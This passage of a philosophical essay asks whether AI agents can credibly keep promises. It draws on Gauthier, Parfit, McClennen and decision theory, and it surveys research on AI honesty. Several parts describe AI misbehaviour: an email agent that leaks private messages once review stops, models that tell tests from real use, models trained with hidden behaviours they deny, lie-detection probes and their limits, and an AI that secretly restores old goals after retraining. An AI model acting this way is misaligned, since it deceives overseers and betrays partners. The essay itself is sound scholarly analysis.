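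This suits copies of one model, which could cooperate without understanding each other's weights. It is less useful to our supplier, because two agents may be exactly alike and both be opportunists. If the supplier's agent learns that the buyer is a copy of itself, it learns only that the buyer is as trustworthy as it is.

An AI can also get around the problem by writing a short program and letting it act. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84 per cent with every name in the code scrambled. The strategies came from a public library and weren't written to fool anyone. In a separate test,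 though, models told to use deception in their code gained no substantial advantage over their opponents.

An AI can make a commitment others can check by having a ten-line script send a payment due on Friday. But the script is outside the AI and covers only the decisions handed to it, so it doesn't show that the AI is honest about anything else.

### Track records and tests

A partner can also judge an AI by its past behavior. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as a kind of collateral that an agent loses if it cheats. This works only if the agent can't come back under a new name, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes persistent identity a requirement for any reputation system among AI agents.

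Even a spotless record under review doesn't show how an AI will behave when no one is checking. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, imagine an email agent that must never disclose private messages. It forwards none while someone reviews its traffic, but once the review stops, it forwards some to rescue a stalled negotiation. Its record under review is identical to that of an agent that never discloses any. Baum and colleagues argue that training can't distinguish the two either, since it can only reward or penalise behaviour that somebody scores. Disguising scored tests as ordinary use only adds more scored behaviour, and a model can learn to recognise the disguised tests.

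The argument shows what a record can't prove, but not which kind of agent training tends to produce, and Baum and colleagues take no position on that. A supplier also doesn't need proof, only a good enough chance of being right, such as the two-in-three accuracy at which honesty becomes advantageous in the trust game. A clean record rules out agents that cheat while someone is watching. It can also be evidence against agents that cheat only when they think no one is watching, provided they sometimes misjudge this.

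Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the best model, if shown one transcript of a test and one of real use, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. They expect more capable models to do better, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence that a model's commitment is real.

Simulation suits neural networks because a partner can run a network without understanding it, but the same problem limits it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that usually simulates the other program and copies its action, but with a small probability cooperates without simulating. That small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. A supplier with access to the buyer's model could run it through a mock sale and see whether it pays. The result is informative only if the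 model can't distinguish the mock sale from a real one.

### Looking inside

Asking the AI whether it is honest helps very little. Language models learn from human writing, including sincere promises, and can write what a sincere person would write without being sincere. They can also write an angry reply as easily as a calm one. This undercuts a suggestion by one commenter on the surgeons essay that anger at being lied to might be weak evidence of a real aversion to lying, since anger may be hard to fake. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models that researchers gave hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties. The models do not confess to these behaviours when asked.

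Researchers have therefore tried to detect lies from a model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, although one was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts showed which model was lying, but the probe detected 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

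If a partner in the trust game could judge agents that well, an honest agent would expect 2.94 and an opportunist 1.24. This is far better than people manage with each other, but there are several reasons not to expect such results in practice. Hollinsworth and colleagues built the lying model for the purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that testing a detector properly requires cases that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that too few exist. Probes can also detect something that usually accompanies truth instead of truth itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes in cases where the two differed. In one, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Each of the eight failed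 at least one of the three tests, though the paper's new probe passed them all. The eight were simpler than the best probes in *Telling FIBS*, so the best ones may not fail in the same way.

The bigger difficulty is that a probe of this kind detects statements the model believes to be false, and an AI can break a promise it made sincerely. An AI that recalculates whether to keep its promises may expect on Monday to pay on Friday. A probe would correctly find no lie on Monday, but the AI would still keep the money if it reached a different answer on Friday. The supplier could ask what the AI would do if it could keep the money undetected, but an honest answer could still be wrong if the AI mispredicts its own behavior.

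The supplier also usually can't see inside the buyer's model, so someone with access has to run the probe and report the result. That is often the developer, who profits if customers trust the system. A developer's guarantee still has some value, because the developer has assets and a reputation to lose, and the supplier can sue. This risk gives the developer a reason to prevent betrayal, whatever the AI's own disposition.

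### When the developer changes the model

Even a correct reading of an AI's disposition can go out of date. Suppose the buyer's AI sincerely promises on Monday to pay on Friday, and its developer retrains it on Wednesday. The AI has not broken its word, but the system that decides on Friday may have a different disposition from the one that promised. Miller and colleagues worried that an AI might secretly arrange to restore its old goals. A developer can also change an AI's goals openly, for unrelated reasons, without knowing that the AI has made a promise.

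Retraining also weakens the usual penalty for cheating. Gauthier's case for constrained maximization assumes that others can partly read an agent's disposition, and that cheats suffer when others shut them out of later dealings. Baum and colleagues argue that a trained model meets neither condition, since training reveals too little about its disposition and the model loses nothing by being replaced. The second claim is less certain than they suggest, because replacing a model could set back any goals it has about the world. But a firm that swaps in a new model after a scandal does escape some of the penalty.

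One response is to attach the commitment to something that outlasts the model's weights. *Governable Individuals* (2026) proposes that robots and other learning agents have a commitment entered in a public record, and that a separate layer check their actions against it. The agent can't widen its own authority or move to a new model supplier without the operator's signature. The operator can still approve such changes, so a partner has to trust the operator, but the partner can at least see that something has changed.

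A stricter response is to make the AI's disposition irrelevant. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent must formally prove, before each action, that the action respects an agreed contract. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip. The agent can't commit more than €2,000 or send the passport to anyone but the consulate, and the agency receives its €300 fee only once the agent has proved that the hotels are booked and the visa granted. Both sides can verify what checking software is running, and the guarantee covers any agent, including a malicious one or one retrained halfway through.

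Our supplier could ship safely under such a contract without knowing anything about the buyer's AI, as long as the system already held the money and its software and descriptions of the outside world were correct. But the parties have to state their terms precisely enough for a machine to check, or name a fixed procedure whose verdict they will accept. This is manageable for payments and passports but much harder for a duty not to mislead a client. Baum and colleagues, who would rather remove forbidden options than rely on a model's character, accept that for such duties "something disposition-like may be unavoidable".

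## Is it rational to act on a disposition because it pays to have it?

Suppose the supplier ships the goods before being paid because it can tell that the buyer's AI keeps its promises. The buyer has nothing more to gain from the AI's disposition to keep promises, and acting on it now means paying money the buyer could keep. Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that paying is still rational. His best-known critics object mainly to his inference that if a disposition is worth having, it is rational to act on it.

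Gauthier wanted to answer the Foole, a figure in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who sees the point of making agreements but not of keeping them when breaking them would pay. His answer goes as follows:

1. Rational agents try to satisfy their own considered preferences as fully as they can.
2. In situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents who all calculate act by act do worse than agents who all keep their agreements.
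3. People are translucent, so others can often tell who would cheat, and they shut cheats out of agreements.
4. An agent therefore does better as a constrained maximizer than as a straightforward one, provided that there are enough other constrained maximizers and that people read each other well enough.
5. The disposition that serves an agent best is the rational one to have.
6. An act that expresses a rational disposition is itself rational.
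7. So it is rational to keep an agreement even when breaking it would leave the agent better off.

A constrained maximizer does her part in a fair joint plan only if she expects enough others to do theirs that she will gain by it, and she cheats when she is among cheats. In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) reads the argument as implying that someone with the most advantageous disposition would cheat even people who cooperate with everyone. PrudentBot also cheats these unconditional cooperators.

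A constrained maximizer who expects her partner to cooperate will cooperate even on the last occasion, when she has no reputation left to protect. A far-sighted straightforward maximizer may keep his word for years to protect his reputation, but he will cheat on that last occasion.

### When constraint pays

Gauthier worked out when an agent benefits from constraint in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 1. An agent who cheats a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets u''. If neither cooperates, each gets u', which is less than u''.

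Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, everyone else being a straightforward maximizer. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, he exploits her with probability q. (In the trust game, q stood for something else, the accuracy of the partner's judgment.)

Take u' as the starting point for everyone. A constrained maximizer gains u'' − u' when she meets another and they recognise each other, which happens with probability rp. She loses u' when a cheat exploits her, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u' when he exploits a constrained one, which happens with probability rq. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

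- Constrained maximizer: u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'
- Straightforward maximizer: u' + rq(1 − u')

Subtracting u' from both and dividing by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition. Constraint pays when

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u'))

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains by exploiting someone with what each of two cooperators gains by cooperating. The second term covers what constrained maximizers lose to cheats, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. If u'' is 2/3, u' is 1/3 and half the population are constrained maximizers, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so p must be more than three times q. Suppose that in this population constrained maximizers recognise each other two thirds of the time (p = 2/3). If cheats exploit them in a fifth of the encounters between the two groups (q = 1/5), constrained maximizers do better, with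 an expected utility of 0.411 against 0.400 for cheats. If q rises to a quarter, they do worse, with 0.403 against 0.417.

With the same payoffs, the required ratio is 11 when one person in ten is constrained, and it falls towards 2 as the constrained share approaches 100%. A lone constrained maximizer among cheats gains nothing, however well she reads people, because she has nobody to cooperate with.

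To compare the condition more easily with the evidence on human judgment, we can assume that each person has the same probability, a, of reading another's disposition correctly, independently of what the other person thinks. Two constrained maximizers cooperate only if both judge correctly, so p is a². A cheat will cheat whatever he thinks of his partner, so he exploits a constrained maximizer whenever she misjudges him, and q is 1 − a. In an evenly divided population, constraint is then advantageous only if a is above about 0.79. The experiments on strangers suggested an accuracy of about 0.6, which makes p/q only 0.9.

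Gauthier's calculation omits the possibility that a constrained maximizer misjudges another and exploits her by accident. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) includes it. Under the assumptions above, this lowers the required accuracy to 0.75, because a payoff of 1 for one player and 0 for the other averages more than the 1/3 that each gets when neither cooperates. Strangers who have talked for half an hour still fall well short of that accuracy. Constraint can therefore be advantageous, but whether it is remains an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a village and an anonymous market.

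### The fatal threat

Even where a disposition benefits the person who has it, Gauthier has to show that it is rational to act on it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, grants him the assumption that people can't hide their dispositions. Being trustworthy may then benefit someone, but so may being disposed to ignore threats, and Parfit tests Gauthier's reasoning on the latter disposition.

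Two people are on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other makes himself someone who ignores threats, because that is the only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. In his early statements, Gauthier held that it is rational to act on a disposition if the agent acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make his life go better. The man who ignores threats had that belief, so it would be rational for him to keep the coconut and die, which Gauthier at first accepted.

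Gauthier later revised his view, holding that it is rational to act on a disposition only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. The man can see that his disposition is about to kill him, so he may rationally hand over the coconut. Gauthier therefore conceded that having a good reason to adopt a disposition does not guarantee that acting on it later will be rational. Parfit thinks this hardly damages Gauthier's defence of morality, since most of the moral constraints Gauthier defends would also pass the new test.

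The revised view still lets past benefits outweigh a present disaster. Suppose the man's disposition to ignore threats once saved his life, perhaps because it led him to disobey an order that would have killed him. The disposition has then made his life go better on the whole, even if it kills him today, so the revised view again implies that it is rational for him to refuse. Suppose also that rescuers have just landed on the beach, so that giving in would no longer mean slavery. Gauthier would have to agree that the man should now try to get rid of his disposition. But if it is irrational to keep the disposition, Parfit argues, it can't be rational to die by acting on it. Parfit admits that there is some appeal in standing by a burdensome promise when someone has gained from being trustworthy, but he sees none in standing by a habit of ignoring threats.

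Parfit suggests a simpler version, in which it is rational to act on a disposition if having it is making the agent's life go better at the time. Gauthier seemed to accept this version when he discussed the robber and the drug. The man on the island can then rationally hand over the coconut, even if his disposition benefited him in the past.

Under this simpler version, Gauthier's argument no longer covers the case he cared about most. He has shown at most that trustworthiness benefits people while they negotiate agreements. It may also benefit them when they have to carry out an old agreement while negotiating a new one. But some promises can be broken quickly and in secret, with no other deal under way. While breaking such a promise, the agent would be better off without the disposition, so this version makes it rational to break it.

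Perhaps the man on the island chose too crude a disposition, and should have ignored every threat except fatal ones. Gauthier replied that any exception might have made the disposition less useful from the start. A bomber who could see the exception would make only fatal threats. Parfit adds that if we allow an exception here, we must allow similar ones for promises, which would undermine Gauthier's argument. But a similar exception for promises would not undermine it. A supplier could accept a customer who keeps every promise except when keeping it would be fatal, because such cases are rare. Gauthier has to defend promise-keeping in ordinary cases, where the customer would merely gain by breaking a promise, and a customer who made an exception for those would be no use to the supplier.

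It also doesn't help Gauthier to say that a truly trustworthy person is unable to break her word. Parfit argues that if the man on the island can't bring himself to hand over the coconut, his inability may spare him some kinds of criticism, but it doesn't make his death rational.

### Acts as side effects

The man who takes the drug to defeat the robber also does senseless things while it lasts, such as burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier accepted that these acts are rational and pointed out that they help the man, because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit therefore changes the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does, which means the burning achieves nothing. The burning still comes from a disposition that is saving the man's family, and on all three versions of Gauthier's view it is rational,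 which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

Keeping a promise looks different from burning manuscripts, because it is what the other party wanted when they agreed to the deal. Gauthier argued similarly about nuclear deterrence that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, because the intention will probably prevent an attack, then it is rational to retaliate if the attack comes anyway. The philosopher David Lewis agreed that it is rational to form the intention, but not that it is rational to carry it out. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires.

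Parfit replies that the intention itself deters an enemy and the disposition itself wins a partner's trust, so the benefits don't come from the actions. An agent who adopts the disposition must expect to perform the unprofitable acts that come with it, but those acts are only unwelcome side effects.

This reply works only if others respond to the disposition and not to the act. If the supplier could infallibly predict whether the AI would pay on Friday, the AI could not get the goods without paying. Dean (1997), in *A Defence of Constrained Maximization*, notes that an agent gets the chance to exploit her partner only if he has misjudged what she will choose. The awkward cases for constrained maximizers therefore arise only when someone makes a mistake, whereas straightforward maximizers do badly together even when they predict each other perfectly. That counts in Gauthier's favour if a theory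 of rationality should first of all suit agents who make no mistakes. But real partners make mistakes, and an agent who can get away with cheating still needs a reason not to. Edward McClennen looks for that reason in the whole plan, including the payment.

### Kagan's dilemma

Gauthier's original argument for moving from the disposition to the act began with the standard theory of rationality, on which an act is rational if it can be expected to turn out best for the agent. People might do better if they instead believed Gauthier's theory, on which an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition, because this would make it easier for them to become trustworthy. By the standard theory, it would therefore be rational for them to change their minds. As Darwall explains in *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (1986), Gauthier went further and concluded that the theory people should accept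 is also the correct one.

Parfit reports a short objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. The standard theory and Gauthier's are incompatible, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what we ought to believe according to it. Either way, the argument for Gauthier's theory doesn't support it.

Gauthier later stopped relying on the standard theory and argued directly that people do better if they accept his own theory. But a belief can be useful and still be false, as Gauthier himself agreed when he imagined a demon who rewards people for certain beliefs about rationality. In Parfit's version, the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. Unless there is some reason to think Gauthier's theory is true, he has shown at most that it is useful to believe that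 morality is rational.

On the standard theory, being rational can be a curse, because rational people can lose out when others won't deal with them. Gauthier also counted it in favour of his theory that it rules this out. Parfit doesn't see why a theory of rationality should do so, since someone could reward crazy reasoning and the reasoning would still be crazy.

Dean thinks Kagan's dilemma fails because the standard theory and constrained maximization conflict only in some cases. They agree whenever everyone else's behaviour is fixed and only the agent's own choice can vary. If choosing a disposition is such a choice, the standard theory can be right about it even though constrained maximization is the right theory overall. Gauthier did describe the choice this way, with each agent taking other people's dispositions as fixed and picking the best disposition for herself.

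The assumption that other people's dispositions are fixed suits a newcomer better than a whole society. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what follows if some people's dispositions depend on the agent's own. Franssen suggests that Gauthier's argument may apply only to a single agent joining a population of simple rule-followers. The developer of an AI system might be in roughly that position at first, if the system's partners have settled habits. The assumption fails once those partners start choosing their dispositions with the new system in mind.

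Dean also offers Gauthier a different argument, in which acts do not inherit their rationality from dispositions. He proposes that a theory of rationality has an aim, such as satisfying one's preferences, and a policy for choosing acts. If constrained maximization is the policy that best achieves the aim, an act is rational because it follows that policy. This argument avoids Kagan's dilemma, but the fatal threat remains a problem, since ignoring every threat could also be the best policy.

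### Changing what the agent wants

MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's theory fails by its own standard. He had already pointed out in *Two Gauthiers?* (1989) that the most advantageous disposition changes during the game. Before the partner acts, being a constrained maximizer can win the partner's cooperation. Once the partner has cooperated, that disposition can only make the agent give up a gain. It is then best to be a straightforward maximizer, so by Gauthier's standard it is rational to become one and cheat. If the agent can't switch, her original disposition causes her to cooperate but doesn't make cooperating rational.

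Dean finds it perverse to say that the best policy for a situation becomes the wrong one merely because the situation arises. He is right that the agent has learned nothing new. MacIntosh accepts that the agent foresaw everything, but argues that having the disposition has different effects once the partner has acted. Dean judges the disposition before the situation arises, while MacIntosh judges it after the partner has acted. Neither gives the other a reason to change standpoint, and I know of no neutral argument that would.

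MacIntosh's own solution is for the agent to change its preferences. Coming to prefer mutual cooperation to cheating a cooperator isn't enough if the players choose in secret. Suppose that after this change the agent values mutual cooperation at 40, cheating a cooperator at 30, mutual cheating at 20 and being cheated at 10. If the other player is equally likely to cooperate or cheat, cooperating and cheating are both worth 25 on average, so the agent has no reason to choose one over the other.

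MacIntosh therefore has the agent come to prefer cooperating with those who have similar preferences and are likely to act on them, and cheating everyone else. If the players can see each other's preferences, the agent has a reason to cooperate with a similar player even before it knows what that player has done. If each player instead merely preferred to cooperate provided the other preferred to cooperate, neither would yet have a definite preference for the other to respond to.

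MacIntosh argues that an agent able to choose its preferences would judge new ones by how well having them would serve its old ones, not by how easy they are to satisfy, because agents don't seek satisfaction for its own sake. A wish to cooperate with everybody, including cheats, would be easy to satisfy, but having it would serve the agent's old preferences badly.

The agent maximises in the ordinary way both when it changes its preferences to serve its old ones and when it keeps its word to serve its new ones. After the partner has cooperated, it has no reason to change back, since it no longer prefers the gain from cheating. Miller and colleagues imagined an AI that does much the same, rewriting its utility function so that Alice will believe its promise. MacIntosh's agents come to care about doing the right thing for its own sake, so they end up with a non-instrumental commitment that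 they acquired for instrumental reasons. To accept this account, Gauthier would have to give up the idea that keeping a promise constrains the agent's pursuit of what it wants.

Sobel rejects the idea that a preference is rational because having it is beneficial. Someone who is sure that only people who don't want wealth ever gain it could still rationally want wealth. Sobel's test is whether the desire would survive full reflection on wealth itself, leaving aside the effects of desiring it. If he is right, MacIntosh has only moved Gauthier's problem from acts to preferences. The fatal threat would also be a problem in a new form, because a man who had come to value defying threats above his own life would be doing what he most wanted when he defied the threat and the bomb went off.

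In the later essays of *Rational Deliberation* (2022), Gauthier gave up the claim that an act is rational only if it maximises, as Hurley explains in a review of the collection. He argues instead that rational agents do their part in a Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. On this view, having made a promise is itself a reason to keep it. Gauthier compares this with friendship, whose benefits are available only to people who act for reasons of friendship and not for the benefits.

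This is Gauthier's largest concession. He meant his earlier argument to persuade the Foole from premises the Foole already held. His later argument requires the Foole to accept a different account of rationality, although Gauthier thinks a maximizer's own aims should lead him to it.

### What survives

Parfit agrees with Gauthier that it can be rational to acquire the disposition. By the standard theory of rationality, an agent that can't hide its dispositions and would do better by being trustworthy should become trustworthy if it can. This argument needs only that theory and favourable facts, such as a high enough ratio of p to q. Showing that it is rational to act on the disposition requires a further principle, and each one that Gauthier tried either makes it rational to die over a coconut, permits secret cheating, or gives up the theory he started from.

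The disagreement would matter in practice if nobody could acquire a disposition while believing it irrational to act on it. Gauthier made a similar claim about deterrence, that people who thought retaliation irrational could not form the intention to retaliate. Parfit answers that the man with the robber does something similar by taking a drug. He grants that such methods have drawbacks, and that someone who thought the later act rational might be able to form the intention just by deciding to. An AI system doesn't have to decide, because its developer can try to train it to have the disposition. But if the system later came to agree with Parfit, it would see keeping a promise to its own disadvantage as a mistake, and might look for a way to stop doing so.

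## Can an agent keep its word by sticking to the best plan?

Edward McClennen thought that a rational agent settles on the best plan open to it and then carries it out, even if at a later step another act would seem better when that step is considered alone. He called this resolute choice. On his view, an agent that regards paying the supplier as a mistake is wrong to judge that act by itself. A resolute agent pays on Friday because paying is part of the best plan it could make on Monday, so it needs no attachment to honesty for its own sake.

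### Three ways of choosing over time

In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) uses Homer's story of Ulysses, who wants to get home but knows that once he hears the Sirens sing he will want to stay with them. Ulysses would be myopic if he planned to sail past without considering what he will want when he gets there. He is sophisticated if he predicts his later choice and plans around it, as he does in the story by having his crew tie him to the mast. He would be resolute if he listened untied and sailed on because that was his plan. McClennen sets aside the reading in which the song overpowers Ulysses and focuses on agents who reason well but weigh their options afresh at every step.

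In the trust game, the agent can make a plan before the partner decides, and it acts only if the partner trusts it. The payoffs below assume the partner can tell how the agent chooses.

| Way of choosing | Plan at the start | What it does if the partner trusts it | Agent gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | Honour the trust | Betrays | 1 |
| Sophisticated | Expect no trust, since it would betray | Betrays | 1 |
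| Resolute | Honour the trust | Honours | 3 |

The myopic agent means what it says at the start, so a partner who checked only for lies would trust it and get 0, while the agent would get 5.

The sophisticated agent can get more than 1 by paying for a commitment device. If a bond that makes betrayal unprofitable costs it 0.5, it ends up with 2.5, while the resolute agent needs no bond and gets the full 3. McClennen calls arrangements like the bond second best, because enforcement uses up resources and invades privacy, and people still keep the rules only some of the time.

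McClennen borrows the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between maxims and the rules of a practice. A maxim sums up what has usually worked, and anyone may set it aside when the reasons behind it favor doing something else. People who take part in a practice give up the right to decide each case by the reasons behind its rules, though they can still argue about whether to change the rules. The sophisticated agent treats "Pay your suppliers" as a maxim, while the resolute agent treats it as a rule of a practice.

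To treat sticking to the best plan as a rule of practice, an agent has to reject what McClennen calls separability, the principle that an agent at any point in a plan should choose as it would if it faced the remaining options for the first time. Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, sets separability beside two other requirements that also sound reasonable. One is that a plan that was acceptable at the start should stay acceptable while the agent carries it out. The other is that an agent should reach the same outcome whether it settles everything in one move or chooses step by step.

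None of the three agents meets all of these requirements in the trust game. The myopic agent abandons its own plan. The sophisticated agent would choose to honour trust if it could visibly fix all its conduct in one move, but it isn't trusted when it has to choose step by step. The resolute agent violates separability. It would take 5 if simply offered 3 or 5, but it takes 3 after its partner has trusted it, a distinction many people also make.

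### Five is still more than three

McClennen argues that the resolute agent does better by its own standards. It has the same preferences as the sophisticated agent but gets 3 instead of 1. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (1988) grants that the agent would most prefer to get 5 by cheating after its partner has trusted it, but points out that this isn't possible when the partner can see what kind of agent it is dealing with.

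The problem arises at the last step, after the partner has trusted the agent. The agent can then get 5 by breaking that trust or 3 by honouring it, and it has always preferred 5 to 3. McClennen rightly notes that an agent who changes course here has learned nothing new. This distinguishes resoluteness from stubbornness, since a resolute agent can still revise its plan when something unexpected happens. But the sophisticated agent can reply that it never planned to honour the trust, so it hasn't changed course.

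A second defence appeals to the agent's interests both when it makes the plan and when it acts on it. Adrian Piper explains in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that, on McClennen's proposal, the agent must be able to defend the plan at both times. Devices and inner conflict use up resources that the agent values at both times, so its later self also benefits from being able to rely on plans. On Friday our buyer's AI can agree that 3 is better than the 1 it would have got without trust, or the 2.5 it would have got with a bond. But the goods have arrived by then, and its options are 3 and 5. The defence shows that the AI is fortunate to be resolute, which leaves the same gap between disposition and act that Parfit found in Gauthier's argument for constrained maximization.

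McClennen also denies that a resolute agent acts against its preferences. The agent prefers to pay when paying completes its plan, although it would rank the outcomes by themselves the other way. If so, its choice to pay at the last step needs no further explanation, but the agent now cares about something besides the payoffs in the table. This makes it much like MacIntosh's agents, who change their preferences so that they most want to keep their word.

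Verbeek adds an objection from the philosopher David Velleman. The argument for resoluteness selects a way of choosing by its results. But selecting by results is itself a way of choosing, and the dispute is about which way of choosing is rational. Verbeek concludes that success is relevant but not decisive, and that each of the three ways of choosing can be rational in suitable circumstances.

### The toxin puzzle

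Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, isolates the last step by removing the partner. The billionaire pays a million dollars for tonight's intention to drink tomorrow, and nothing for drinking. Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out his reasoning, which in outline is:

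1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, whatever you then do.
2. You will therefore have no good reason to drink, and the pain will be a good reason not to.
3. You know this tonight.
4. You can't intend to do something that you believe you will have good reason not to do and no good reason to do.
5. So you can't form the intention, and you won't get the money.

Gauthier accepts the fourth step and rejects the second. He compares whole courses of action. If you intend to drink and then drink, you get a million dollars and a day of illness. If you do neither, you get nothing. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be better still, but you can't plan that, because you can't intend to drink unless you believe you will. So the best course you can adopt includes drinking. Your reason to drink comes from that plan and doesn't depend on what drinking will achieve.

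Levy replies that the intention can be rational and the act irrational, because the billionaire rewards only the intention. He also rejects the suggestion that you have made yourself a promise. He argues that a promise made to yourself purely for profit creates no moral duty, and that the practical reason it gives you is to serve your own interests overall. By tomorrow afternoon, you do that best by not drinking.

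That part of Levy's argument doesn't apply to the supplier's case, because the buyer's AI made its promise to someone else, who has acted on it and will lose out if the AI breaks it. So one can hold that you may pour the toxin away but the AI must still pay. The reason to pay is then the promise rather than the plan.

### Temptation

Many people who would pour the toxin away think it rational to stick to a diet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme case from Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week it seems worth going up. At 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to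 return to 0. He needs to choose a stopping point and stick to it, even though going up one more setting would always look better. A buyer who pays each invoice a day later than the last could lose its supplier in the same way, though no single day's delay would have mattered.

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1999) defends sticking to plans in such cases but not in the toxin case. He starts from how plans help us organise our own activities and coordinate them with other people's. He holds that a planner should take seriously how things will look at the end of the plan. The man with the device will regret it if he keeps going up, which gives him a reason to stop where he planned. Someone who doesn't drink the toxin has a million dollars, no illness and nothing to regret.

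Bratman also holds that you shouldn't form an intention if you believe that you should revise it when the time comes, so he concludes that it isn't rational even to form the intention to drink. Richard Holton finds this principle too strict, according to Carl Ginet's review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). A smoker who resolves to quit may know that if she thought the matter over at a party, she would decide that one cigarette was fine. The principle would then forbid her resolution. Holton proposes a weaker version, which forbids only intentions that you believe you should both reconsider and revise.

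On Holton's account, a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let temptation deflect the first. Temptation usually works by changing people's judgment, so a smoker who has resolved to quit is safer if she doesn't reopen the question. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, doubts that the second intention helps much. If a cigarette seems to give the smoker a reason to smoke, and she can't sensibly smoke without first reconsidering her resolution, it will seem to give her an equally strong reason to reconsider. Liberman suggests replacing the second intention with a desire. Cohen and Handfield, in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, treat resolve as a capacity separate from the capacities to judge what is best and to decide on it. Their example is a diner who has ordered salmon and needs to stop deliberating as other tempting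 dishes go past.

Holton thinks that if you reconsidered drinking the toxin, you should decide against it, but he finds it harder to say whether you should reconsider. It is a good habit to reconsider a plan when the reason for it has gone, as it has here, because the money is already in the bank. But you also foresaw the temptation not to drink, and it is a good habit not to let a temptation you foresaw make you reconsider.

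Ginet separates the cases more clearly. When the smoker makes her resolution, she regards the later change of mind as an error. When you form the intention to drink the toxin, you can already see that changing your mind tomorrow would be correct. So the smoker can reasonably hope that she won't reconsider, and you can't. Holton might reply that you do have something to hope for, since you probably can't form the intention at all if you know you will reconsider. But this reply again relies on the benefit of having the disposition.

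Once the supplier has shipped, a buyer's AI that cares only about the payoffs in the table is like the person with the toxin. Its judgment that 5 is more than 3 is correct, it would have agreed with that judgment on Monday, and it will not regret cheating. Under Bratman's test, it therefore has no reason to pay. But if the AI is tempted to cheat because it has miscalculated, for instance by underestimating the chance that the supplier will sue, it is like the smoker, and sticking to the plan saves it from a mistake.

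### Choosing a policy instead of an act

McClennen allowed that an agent might be guided by what it would have resolved to do if it had considered the matter beforehand. Several newer theories of rational choice build on a similar idea. If they are right, an agent could keep its word without making a resolution or having any commitment to honesty.

The standard illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers it a lift if it agrees to withdraw $1,000 in the city and give it to her. She can't enforce this, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

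An agent that follows causal decision theory picks the act with the best effects. In the city, paying has no good effects, so it refuses. An agent that follows evidential decision theory picks the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. In the city, if it learned that it had paid, it would learn only that it was $1,000 poorer, so it refuses too. If they can foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves both in the desert. A myopic agent would do better, because it would sincerely promise to pay, pass the lie detector and then refuse in the city. To protect herself against such agents, the driver would have to predict what they will do as well as check whether they mean what they say.

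An agent following functional decision theory asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The driver bases her decision on a model of that procedure, so when the agent imagines the procedure producing a refusal, it also imagines the driver foreseeing the refusal and driving off. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the driver's model to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's stays the same.

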